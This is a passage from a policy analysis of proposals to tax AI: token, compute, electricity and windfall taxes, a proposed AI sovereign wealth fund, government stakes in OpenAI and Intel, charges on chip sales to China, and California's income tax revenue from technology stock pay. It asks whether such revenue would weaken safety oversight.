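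If that count failed, the government would tax an assumed number of tokens. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway, which uses official "norm" prices in taxing oil. An independent commission would publish the average number of tokens per request for each type of model, adjusted for language, since a sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. A developer that reported suspiciously few tokens would pay tax on the average. The auditor would still have to establish which model the developer ran, and the commission would have to keep the averages up to date. A fair average would also be hard to find, because a short question may use a few hundred tokens while an AI agent that works for hours may use millions.

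As a last resort, the law would make developers show outside auditors how their models generate text. Developers would resist this to protect their trade secrets. Auditors would also need proof that the system they inspect is the one that served customers, and it is technically difficult to provide this without exposing customers' data or slowing the service. Secure hardware might help, since some chips can run a program in a sealed area and certify which program it was, but researchers have yet to make this work for token counts at scale. Irwin and colleagues concede that a token tax today would have to rely on this inside access, because the technical problems with the two easier kinds of audit remain unsolved.

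Much of this system may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the price, because inspectors can check what customers paid, as VAT inspectors already do. Counting tokens matters more when the law sets a fixed charge per token, or when a developer bundles AI with other products and the bill shows no separate price. The cloud company may also be a poor auditor. Google develops models and runs them in its own data centers, so it would audit itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that does both.

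Companies that run AI on their own machines would not appear in the cloud records. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring built into the hardware and an international registry of advanced chips. But their tax exempts business use, so a company that used a model only for its own work would owe nothing even if officials found it. One of their main reasons for the tax is to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers, and the exemption undercuts this because an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no token tax.

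### Why economists would exempt business use

Korinek and Lockwood would also exempt AI that businesses use in production, for as long as people consume most of what the economy produces. They rely on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government should avoid taxes that push companies toward costlier ways of making things.

Suppose a clinic can have AI read a scan for $80 or pay a person $90 to do it. A 20 percent tax on business AI raises the cost of the AI reading to $96, so the clinic chooses the person. The government collects nothing from the tax, and each reading costs $10 more than it would have without the tax. If the government instead taxes the patient's bill at the same rate whichever method the clinic uses, the clinic still chooses the AI and the government collects revenue.

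The example changes if the $90 includes $12 of payroll tax. The person then costs the economy only $78, and the existing tax system makes AI look cheaper. A modest tax on business AI would correct the distortion. Korinek and Lockwood also cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that supports discouraging labor-replacing technology when compensating workers in other ways is costly. They add that this approach stops working once labor has lost most of its value. The case for taxing business AI is therefore strongest early, while the tax can still affect which jobs survive.

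A tax on every business sale also builds up along a supply chain. In this example, each seller pays 3 percent and passes it on in full:

| Seller | Cost of AI bought | Value added | Tax | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | none | $100.00 | $3.00 | $103.00 |
| Company that customizes the model | $103.00 | $50.00 | $4.59 | $157.59 |
| Company that sells a legal assistant | $157.59 | $50.00 | $6.23 | $213.82 |

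The companies in the chain pay a total of $13.82 on $200 of value, an effective rate of 6.9 percent. A single company that did all three jobs would pay $6. This difference would give companies a reason to merge and give developers that already sell their own applications an advantage over smaller rivals. A VAT avoids the problem by letting each business reclaim the tax on what it buys.

Casar's bill could cause some of this buildup, because it covers companies that modify models as well as those that develop them. Counting deals between affiliates would reduce the advantage of merging. In the same interview, Casar defended taxing AI directly, arguing that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while corporate profits might be unrelated to AI. This is a fair reason to link the revenue to the problem, but it doesn't resolve the objection about efficiency.

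### What else a government could tax

The table compares token taxes with the main alternatives. Whoever sends the tax to the government often passes the cost on, so the fourth column is a judgment about who would end up paying.

| Tax | Base | Ease of measurement | Who probably bears the cost | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Number or value of tokens | Easy from invoices, hard from outside counts | Mostly customers | Run a model privately or buy from an untaxed foreign seller |
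| Compute tax on training | Computing power used to train models | Fairly easy in large clouds, hard on private chips | Developers and investors, then customers | Train abroad or more efficiently |
| Electricity tax | Power that data centers use | Easy, because utilities meter it | Data center operators and all their customers | Build elsewhere or use less power |
| Revenue tax | Sales of AI services | Easy for a specialist, hard when AI comes in a bundle | Customers, or owners if customers would leave | Assign sales to other products |
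| Windfall tax | Profit above a set return | Hard | Mostly owners | Move profits abroad or enlarge deductions |
| Windfall clause | Profit above a level the company accepts | Depends on the agreement | Owners | Decline to sign |

A compute tax is a charge on the computing power used to train or run AI models. Irwin and colleagues think it may be easier to audit than a token tax, but its base can shrink while AI becomes more useful. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, its compute tax halves even though the output may replace just as much human work. Gordon and Patel object that taxing training discourages the work that makes models better. People worried about dangerous models could see that as an advantage, but the tax would also earn the government more whenever companies trained larger models.

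Economists disagree about whether taxing computing equipment would hurt workers. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Brian Albrecht compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. He would rather make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts people gather with them. According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics undermine this reasoning. Equipment raises wages when workers need it to do their jobs, but if it can do the whole job, investing in more of it may not help them at all. Albrecht's view fits an economy where most AI still works alongside people, so the tax's effect on workers could change as AI improves.

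Electricity is the easiest base to measure. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a tax approved by Virginia lawmakers as apparently the first in the United States tied directly to data centers' power use. Utilities meter the power, and nobody has to define a token. But meter readings don't separate AI from other computing, such as processing bank records or streaming video. Faivre and Cen point out that even a web search is hard to classify, because the results may later help train a model.

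An electricity tax can also compensate people who live near data centers. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of data center demand. Ohio's regulator responded with a minimum charge instead of a tax. It required large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The charge covers a cost that a tax on electricity use would miss, since a utility may build power lines for a data center that then uses little electricity.

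Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas estimates the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of use. That would be useful for local projects but is only about 0.03 percent of federal receipts.

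A revenue tax raises more as AI sales grow, regardless of how much the companies spend on chips. Senator Ron Wyden has suggested taxing the revenue of companies that operate American data centers and ending their first-year depreciation deductions. AI revenue is easy to identify in the accounts of a company that sells only AI, but it is much harder to determine how much of an office software subscription pays for the AI assistant included in it.

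A windfall tax would take a share of unusually high profits, though Korinek and Lockwood warn that some of those profits may only reward investors for taking a risk. If ten developers each invested $10 billion, nine lost everything and one earned back $120 billion, the group would gain $20 billion, or 20 percent. A 50 percent tax on the winner's $110 billion gain would take $55 billion and leave the group with a $35 billion loss, so investors who expected the tax would have stayed away.

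The government can solve this by sharing the losses. It would pay half of every developer's investment at the start, $50 billion in all, and later take half of the $120 billion. It would end up with $10 billion, and investors would still earn 20 percent on their own $50 billion. But few governments would want to make large payments to failing AI companies, and without those payments a high tax on successful ones would discourage risky investment.

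A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional profits widely. For example, a company might promise a tenth of its profits above $100 billion and owe nothing if profits stayed below that level. Investors may accept such a promise early on because the threshold seems remote. But a government can't budget for the money unless the clause is a binding contract that names the government as the recipient and defines profit in a way the company can't later change.

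### How much payroll tax a token tax could replace

Federal payroll taxes bring in roughly $1.84 trillion a year, if their 34 percent share of federal revenue in the first ten months of fiscal 2026 held for the whole year. Replacing a tenth of that revenue would take $184 billion. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and AI sales have grown quickly since then. The table therefore starts at $20 billion and includes several higher levels, assuming the tax didn't reduce sales.

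| Taxable AI sales per year | Revenue from a 3% tax | Rate needed to replace a tenth of payroll tax |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.6 billion | 920% |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 184% |
| $500 billion | $15 billion | 37% |
| $2 trillion | $60 billion | 9% |

At the 3 percent rate in Casar's bill, taxable sales would have to exceed $6 trillion, about a fifth of US GDP, to meet the revenue target. Higher rates would drive some customers away. If a 37 percent tax cut sales from $500 billion to $375 billion, it would raise about $138 billion, a quarter less than the target. Gordon and Patel see this conflict in all the leading proposals, since a tax that greatly reduces AI use can't also raise much money from it.

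A token tax could therefore fund a jobs program or a regulator long before it could replace a significant share of labor tax revenue.

### Whether the tax would strengthen oversight

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share its costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for oversight. On oversight, they argue that many rules depend on audits and expertise that governments have not funded. A tax on the sector would give regulators a steady source of money.

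Salinas's electricity tax could cover a $500 million testing agency more than three times over, but none of the leading bills makes testing the first use of the money. Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects on work, which is useful but unrelated to testing models. Salinas would spend the money on public lands, housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) describes a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. A tax would pay for oversight only if Congress chose to spend the revenue that way, and Congress could already fund the same agency from ordinary revenue.

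Reserving the tax revenue for a regulator might protect the regulator from general budget cuts, but it would also tie its budget to the industry's sales. If the agency delayed a popular model, it could lose part of its income, a problem that agencies funded by industry fees also face. Sending the tax to the Treasury and giving the regulator a fixed budget would avoid this.

Faivre and Cen also see a political advantage. The Senate can pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. But the rules for reconciliation exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Congress could probably use reconciliation to tax AI and fund an agency, but not to give that agency the power to block a dangerous model.

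Collecting the tax might give the government information that helps it oversee AI. Token auditors have to establish which model a customer is using, and safety officials need the same information if a company may have replaced the version they approved. Records of training computation would be even more useful. The European Union's AI Act already uses training computation as a rough sign of a model's capability and risk, so a compute tax could help officials find developers they ought to examine.

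Token counts reveal much less about danger. A billion tokens of homework help and a billion tokens of help with cyberattacks would look the same on a tax return. Even an auditor with inside access would check how the model generates text, not whether it can break into a hospital's network. In the system that Irwin and colleagues propose, cloud companies and outside auditors would do most of the technical work, so the government might receive a number and learn little about how to check it. US law also keeps tax returns confidential, so the tax agency could share them with a safety agency only where Congress allowed it. The government would gain technical capacity only if it hired specialists and gave them a legal right to the records.

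The larger risk comes from spending the revenue on something people depend on, such as their jobs. Suppose AI sales reached $2 trillion a year and a 3 percent tax funded one million public jobs at $60,000 each. If a regulator suspended the largest developer's model for six months, and that developer had a quarter of all sales, the fund could lose $7.5 billion, enough to pay 125,000 people for a year. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to other taxed models. A safety order that halted several models at once would leave customers without that option, and the people whose jobs were at risk would have good reason to oppose it.

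### Relocation, innovation and tax competition

Critics object that the tax would send business abroad. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, argues that taxing American providers would subsidize foreign ones, because business customers would switch to them. Taxing sales by the customer's location answers much of this objection, because American and foreign sellers would owe the same tax on a sale to an American, wherever their servers are. The government would still have to make foreign sellers pay, and a multinational customer could avoid the tax by buying through an office in another country.

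Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax. Casar's bill would tax a company that deploys one to reduce its workforce costs. A law firm could download a model, hire no junior lawyers for two years and say it was short of work. Officials would have to prove why the firm didn't hire, and its computer records are unlikely to show the reason. A higher tax on commercial models would give more companies a reason to do the same.

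The AI Daily Brief also objects that falling prices would make the tax either crushing or worthless. This is a problem for a fixed charge, since a tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of $10 but 200 percent to a price of 50 cents. Casar's bill and the proposal by Irwin and colleagues both set the tax as a percentage, so it adjusts with the price. Their revenue would still fall if prices dropped faster than use grew.

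Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive. Irwin and colleagues take this general concern seriously and cite evidence that tax rates influence where innovative companies locate. They would exempt small companies and phase the tax in only once AI profits became very large. But they also want the law passed early, before governments come to rely on AI revenue and lose interest in their citizens' needs. A law with a delayed start could satisfy both aims, though it would give the companies years to lobby against it.

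A small country might face retaliation as well. When European governments taxed the sales of digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, and cite the European Union's privacy and AI laws as proof that a large market can withstand American opposition. Those laws are weak evidence for a tax, since they were not designed to raise money from American companies. Still, a threat against 27 countries at once costs the United States more to carry out than a threat against one.

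Governments compete to host data centers, and many American states exempt data centers' servers from sales tax. Ramzanali counts these exemptions among the tax breaks that help fund the AI boom. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, replies that a generally available exemption for business purchases makes the tax system more neutral, for much the same reason that Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business AI. That defense works if every business gets the exemption, but a state that exempts a data center's servers while taxing a dentist's computer is favoring data centers.

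These exemptions can save a company far more than an electricity tax would take. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay about $8.8 million a year under Salinas's bill. If it bought $3 billion of servers in a state with a 6 percent sales tax, an exemption would save it $180 million, about as much as it would pay in 20 years of the electricity tax. A company choosing between two states would care much more about the exemption. A state that wanted revenue from data centers could start by ending it.

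It is uncertain whether companies would leave. According to Leddy, Tax Foundation analysts think ending depreciation deductions for American data centers, as Wyden and Senator Mark Warner have each proposed, could drive investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about losing data centers to other countries, but expects demand to be strong enough that companies would build them in the United States without subsidies. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them, so at least some states now think they can offer less. Virginia may be in a stronger position than a state still hoping for its first large data center, because companies can't easily move existing buildings and power connections. But they replace the chips every few years and can install the next ones somewhere else.

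## Government stakes in AI companies and in chip sales to China

Shares in a loss-making AI developer may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that owned some of them would gain from the company's growth long before the company paid tax on profits. It would also lose money whenever its own rules made the company less valuable. The US government discussed two plans of this kind in 2026, and since August 2025 it has claimed a share of certain chip sales to China that need its permission.

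### A 50 percent tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on June 18, 2026. The bill would place half of every large AI company in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government. Companies would give the fund new shares rather than cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so an investor who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

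The fund would receive the same mix of share classes that existing owners hold, including the shares with extra votes that some founders use to control their companies. A founder with 60 percent of the votes would drop to 30 percent, and the fund would hold 50 percent.

This tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half owned by the fund, raises $100 billion by selling new shares to investors. It would have to give the fund an equal number of shares for free. The company would then be worth $1.1 trillion, and the fund's half would have grown from $500 billion to $550 billion at the expense of the other existing shareholders. Borrowing the $100 billion would trigger no tax, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

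The tax would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* predicts that it would reach many companies besides the industry's leaders. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. That seems unworkable for Google, whose search engine and AI models share staff, data centers and much of their technology. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's holding to 60 percent.

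Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as Casar's token tax.

### Who would run the fund, and where the cash would come from

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint seven commissioners from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, and they could not work for any of them for five years after leaving.

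The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would choose as many directors for each company's board as its shares allowed, and those directors could pursue the five goals even if that reduced the company's profits. The bill does not rank the goals, so the commission could put solvency ahead of safety and still comply with the law.

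Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value on direct payments, health care, education, housing and similar needs. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first payments could exceed $1,000 a person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, about 6.5 percent of federal receipts and more than three quarters of what the corporate income tax raised in fiscal 2025. The estimate uses share prices from before any such tax, which would probably fall if investors expected half of each board to put other goals ahead of profit. Still, no other proposal to tax the AI industry would create nearly as much dependence on it so quickly.

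It is much less clear how the shares would produce cash. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies typically pay no dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. He was assessing the academic proposal behind the bill, by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, but the problem applies to both. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares. As half-owner, the fund would receive $350 billion in dividends only if the companies paid out $700 billion in all. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together made only $414 billion in US profit in 2025.

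If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its holding in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years. The sales would fund the public's checks but reduce its voting power. The fund could instead use its votes to force the companies to pay dividends, but that would leave them with less money for new data centers and, perhaps, for safety research.

### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

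OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake, which the Financial Times put at 5 percent in early July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea in 2025, and the company and the administration had talked for more than a year without setting terms. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give similar stakes. The shares might have gone into investment accounts for American households.

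Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth about $42.5 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If the public received 5 percent of the stake's value each year, as under the Sanders bill, the payment would be about $6 a person. That is too little to replace lost wages, though it would grow if OpenAI grew and if other developers also contributed stakes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

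The offer's timing raised suspicion because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win the administration's favor. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby mentions government contracts as another possible motive. But Altman had raised the idea long before the dispute over the release, and OpenAI had publicly proposed a national wealth fund, so the dispute can't fully explain the offer.

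No agreement appears to have followed. Axios wrote that an agreement would probably require an act of Congress. The administration could take 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 because it already had grant money for Intel under the 2022 CHIPS Act, which it exchanged for shares. It has no such money set aside for OpenAI.

President Trump has nevertheless shown strong interest in such stakes. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 30 announced government investments in companies, worth $26.7 billion, by July 2026. The Intel shares cost $8.9 billion, and GeekWire later put their value at about $36 billion. Chip shares rose across the industry over the same period, so the gain is little evidence of the government's skill as an investor, but it does make the next stake easier to justify to voters.

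### What a safety rule costs a part-owner

If a new safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10 percent, a government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $5 billion, and one with 50 percent would lose $50 billion.

A government with no shares would also lose money, through lower tax revenue. The economist Dean Baker, whom Avi-Yonah cites, describes the corporate tax as a partnership in which the government already takes 21 percent of the profits. If the company's $1 trillion value reflects its future profits after tax at the full rate, the government's future tax on those profits is worth about $266 billion. The rule would then cost it about $27 billion in tax, far more than the loss on a 5 percent stake. But Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta paid only about 4 percent of their 2025 US profits in corporate tax. At that rate, the tax loss would be between $4 billion and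 $5 billion. A 5 percent stake would then roughly double the government's total loss, and a 50 percent stake would multiply it by about 12.

| Government's interest in the company | Value before the rule | Loss from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax at 4 percent | $45 billion or less | $4–5 billion |
| Corporate tax at 21 percent | $266 billion | $27 billion |
| 5 percent of shares | $50 billion | $5 billion |
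| 50 percent of shares | $500 billion | $50 billion |

These losses would reach the budget slowly. With a 5 percent annual payout, a $50 billion fall in the value of the shares would reduce spending by $2.5 billion a year, a tiny share of the federal budget. But a rule that took 10 percent off the whole $7 trillion fund would reduce the payout by $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. Households would see the smaller check and could blame the regulator for it, but they would not see the benefit of a prevented accident in their bank accounts. Basing the payout on the fund's average value over five years would make the cut more gradual, with a reduction of only about 2 percent in the first year.

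The two roles also conflict outside safety. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that the government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry’s power problem* describes a similar conflict over electricity. Federal officials are gaining more authority over how quickly data centers can connect to the grid, so a government that owned part of these companies would help decide how fast they could grow.

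Owning half of every large AI company could also weaken the government's interest in competition. If one company took customers from another at the same price, the fund's gain on one holding would offset its loss on the other, but a price war would reduce the value of both. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but officials could still see that monopoly profits pay for larger checks. A stake in OpenAI alone would instead tempt officials to favor OpenAI over its competitors.

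### Ownership as a form of oversight

Supporters want public ownership partly because it would give the government more control. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that voting shares and equal representation on boards would let the government block harmful decisions. The essay agrees that concentrated control of AI is an urgent danger but rejects this remedy. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, are more sympathetic. To them, the central question is whether the public will have any real say in how a few companies change work and public debate, and they criticize the Trump administration for taking its stakes with little public discussion.

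A board seat could be valuable to the government because a director can ask for safety test results before a model's release and question the people who ran the tests. An outside regulator may not learn of a problem until months later, if at all. Directors can also challenge a plan while it is still easy to change.

But half the seats might not be enough to stop a dangerous release. If the board is split evenly between the fund and private shareholders, a tied vote blocks a release when the company's rules require board approval, but lets it go ahead when managers can release models on their own authority. The bill leaves this to each company's rules. It also sets no procedure for directors to pass what they learn to a safety agency, and the commission's public reports must leave out confidential information that could move the share price. Only one of the seven commissioners needs experience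 with AI, and the bill caps staff salaries at a federal pay grade far below what AI researchers can earn in industry. Despite its wealth, the fund might therefore lack the technical capacity to judge a test result.

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. The distinction is useful because a stake can do one without the other. Non-voting shares, for example, give the government money but no power. Forkast's *The 5% Gambit* describes the Intel stake as passive, non-voting equity and suggests that OpenAI wants to copy it. Even ordinary voting shares would give the government little say at OpenAI, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes all of OpenAI's directors.

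A golden share, at the other extreme, lets its owner veto certain decisions however little the share is worth. The US government holds one in US Steel, and Britain has used them to keep some control over utilities it sold. Avi-Yonah thinks regulation is the best reason for the government to own part of an AI company and that a golden share is therefore crucial. He criticizes Bearer-Friend and Polcz for offering the public only limited governance rights. That criticism applies less to the Sanders bill, which has no golden share either but would give the fund half of the votes.

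| Arrangement | Public's share of the gains | Power over the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares under a minister | Depends on the size of the stake | Votes and possibly board seats | The same administration regulates the company and profits from it |
| Non-voting shares | Depends on the size of the stake | None | The government has a reason to protect the company and gains no new way to oversee it |
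| Independently run fund with votes | Depends on the size of the stake | Votes that ministers don't control | Congress still spends the payout |
| Golden share | Almost none | Veto over specified decisions | An administration could use the veto for unrelated political ends |

For oversight, non-voting shares look like the worst choice, because they create the conflict of interest without giving the government voting power to offset it. A golden share avoids most of the conflict but would raise no money for displaced workers. Taxes can raise that money, so a government does not need one instrument to provide both revenue and control.

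An independent fund falls in between. Its managers could vote for a costly delay without fearing for their jobs, as long as their protection against dismissal held. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* contrasts funds that legislatures create and supervise with the Trump administration's one-off deals, which it describes as opaque and favorable to the companies. It calls the result corporate capture, though a deal that favors a company doesn't by itself meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Independence also protects only the fund's managers. Members of Congress, who write the laws that regulate AI, would still want share prices to rise if they had promised $1,000 a person.

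The fund could reduce that pressure by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of investments, most of them abroad, as Norway's oil fund does. Its payout would then barely change when Washington restricted an AI company. But the fund would also lose its shareholder votes in AI companies, so the government would again have to choose between revenue and oversight.

A government can also gain access and a veto without owning anything. A law could give inspectors the right to see test results and let an agency stop a release. In June 2026, Washington used export controls to make Anthropic, in which it held no stake, withdraw two models. Ownership might still make the government more alert. Avi-Yonah warns that voters may blame a government shareholder for harm that it failed to stop. That risk might deter politicians from taking a stake, but if the government already held one,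 they would have more reason to prevent a disaster.

### The charge on chip sales to China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely because the chips could strengthen China's military. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it promised to license exports of the chip after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

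The legal basis for the 15 percent was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing export license applications. The government could call the payments voluntary, but a company that needs a license has little freedom to refuse. In its quarterly report that August, Nvidia said officials expected at least 15 percent of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. The companies had little reason to sue, since they might have lost their licenses by winning in court.

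The government stood to receive little money at first. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, which would yield $58.5 million at the same rate. These are upper estimates of what the government was due for those quarters, and the sales figures do not show that either company paid.

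In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 percent. This time the administration used a firmer legal basis. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Trump then imposed by proclamation a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

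An import tariff can apply to these exports because the chips are made in Taiwan and the license rules require testing in the United States before they go on to China. The government charges the tariff when the chips enter the United States, so $1 billion of H200s would bring in $250 million. Chips that stay in American data centers are exempt. A court might still decide that the tariff is in effect an export tax, but the government can now cite a statute to defend it. The Supreme Court's ruling against many of Trump's other tariffs concerned a different law.

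The new terms also produced little revenue at first. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had earned nothing from the small quantities of H200 chips Washington had approved for Chinese customers, and that it did not know whether China would let the chips in.

Revenue probably did not cause the change of policy. The administration promised the H20 licenses in July 2025, before the 15 percent charge became public, and officials gave other reasons at the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to trade talks over rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers buy from China, and argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia had also lobbied hard to keep its Chinese customers. The administration continued to bar Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, although a government that mainly wanted money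 would have started with those, because they would probably have sold for far more.

Revenue may have influenced the timing and terms of the licenses. Nvidia received its first H20 licenses only after Huang met Trump in August, and Trump described the payment as a condition of approval. That is troubling even though the sums were small. A 25 percent charge doesn't make a chip that would help China's military any safer, except by discouraging some sales, and the security law gives no reason to demand money for a harmless one. Once approval has a price, other companies and governments may reasonably conclude that American security limits are negotiable.

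The charge is unlikely to make the federal government dependent on chip sales to China. Huang has estimated the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. If Nvidia won all of it under the 25 percent terms, the tariff would raise $12.5 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of federal receipts. The money would go to the Treasury, so refusing a license would not reduce the budget of the Commerce officials who review them.

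## California's dependence on AI share prices

California is closer than the federal government to depending on the AI industry for revenue. Its income tax raises billions of dollars a year from technology employees who receive part of their pay in shares, and the AI boom has made those shares much more valuable. California also regulates AI developers more than most states do, so its record is an early test of whether such revenue makes a government more lenient toward the industry.

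### How shares become tax revenue

Many technology companies pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares on set dates. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a nonpartisan adviser to California's legislature, each unit becomes a share when it vests, often monthly or quarterly, and tax law treats the share's price on that day as wages. The employer has to withhold state and federal income tax, and typically sells some of the new shares to pay it.

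Suppose an engineer has 1,000 stock units vest in a year and pays state tax at 10 percent. For the same work, California collects $10,000 if the share price is $100, $20,000 if it is $200, and $5,000 if it is $50. If the engineer keeps the shares and later sells them at a higher price, the state also taxes the gain.

Companies usually set the number of stock units in an award years before the last ones vest, so a fall in the share price reduces the tax on existing awards. Companies may then grant more units to keep staff, which would slowly restore some of the revenue.

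Legally this is a tax on labor income, but the amount collected depends on what investors expect AI to earn. A government can therefore come to rely on the AI industry before its revenue from taxing wages falls.

### A growing part of the income tax

The Legislative Analyst's Office first estimated this revenue in 2023. The table uses figures from the news site CalMatters, KQED's *Why California's Tech Industry Tax Contributions Are a Double-Edged Sword*, and the office's updates, including *California Economy and Taxes* (2026).

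| Estimate | Companies counted | Share of income tax withholding | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 4 | More than 6% | At least $5 billion |
| 2025 | 12 | About 10% | About $10 billion |
| December 2026 | 10 | About 13% | About $14 billion |

Part of the first increase may come from counting more companies. The original four were Apple, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the 2025 estimate added the chip company Broadcom and seven others, including Intel, Cisco and PayPal. But the share was already rising before the list grew, from 4 or 5 percent before the pandemic, and it reached 13 percent with fewer companies than in 2025. All the figures are approximate because the office works from company financial reports and has to assume how many employees live in California and how the withholding is split between the state and federal governments.

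Some of the $14 billion would exist without AI, since Apple and PayPal were paying staff in shares long before the boom. AI has more to do with the recent growth. The ten companies' stock pay accounted for nearly 40 percent of the increase in withholding so far in 2026.

Anthropic is not yet among the ten companies. Its share listing produced about $1 billion of one-time withholding in November 2026, roughly a tenth of the income tax California employers withheld that month. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects regular withholding on Anthropic's stock pay to raise the total.

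Other listings may bring in less than the state hopes. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, gives three reasons. At some companies, shares vest with time alone, so employees pay tax on them before the listing. Some employees have sold shares to investors in private sales known as tender offers. And the richest shareholders can borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which postpones the tax on their gains and may avoid it altogether if they leave the shares to heirs.

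Withholding supplies about 70 percent of the state's personal income tax. The Governor's Budget Summary's *Revenue Estimates* put personal income tax at nearly 60 percent of revenue in the General Fund, which pays for most schools, health care and prisons. If those proportions still hold, the ten companies' stock pay supplies between 5 and 6 percent of General Fund revenue. The big technology companies' corporate tax makes up a far smaller share of federal receipts.

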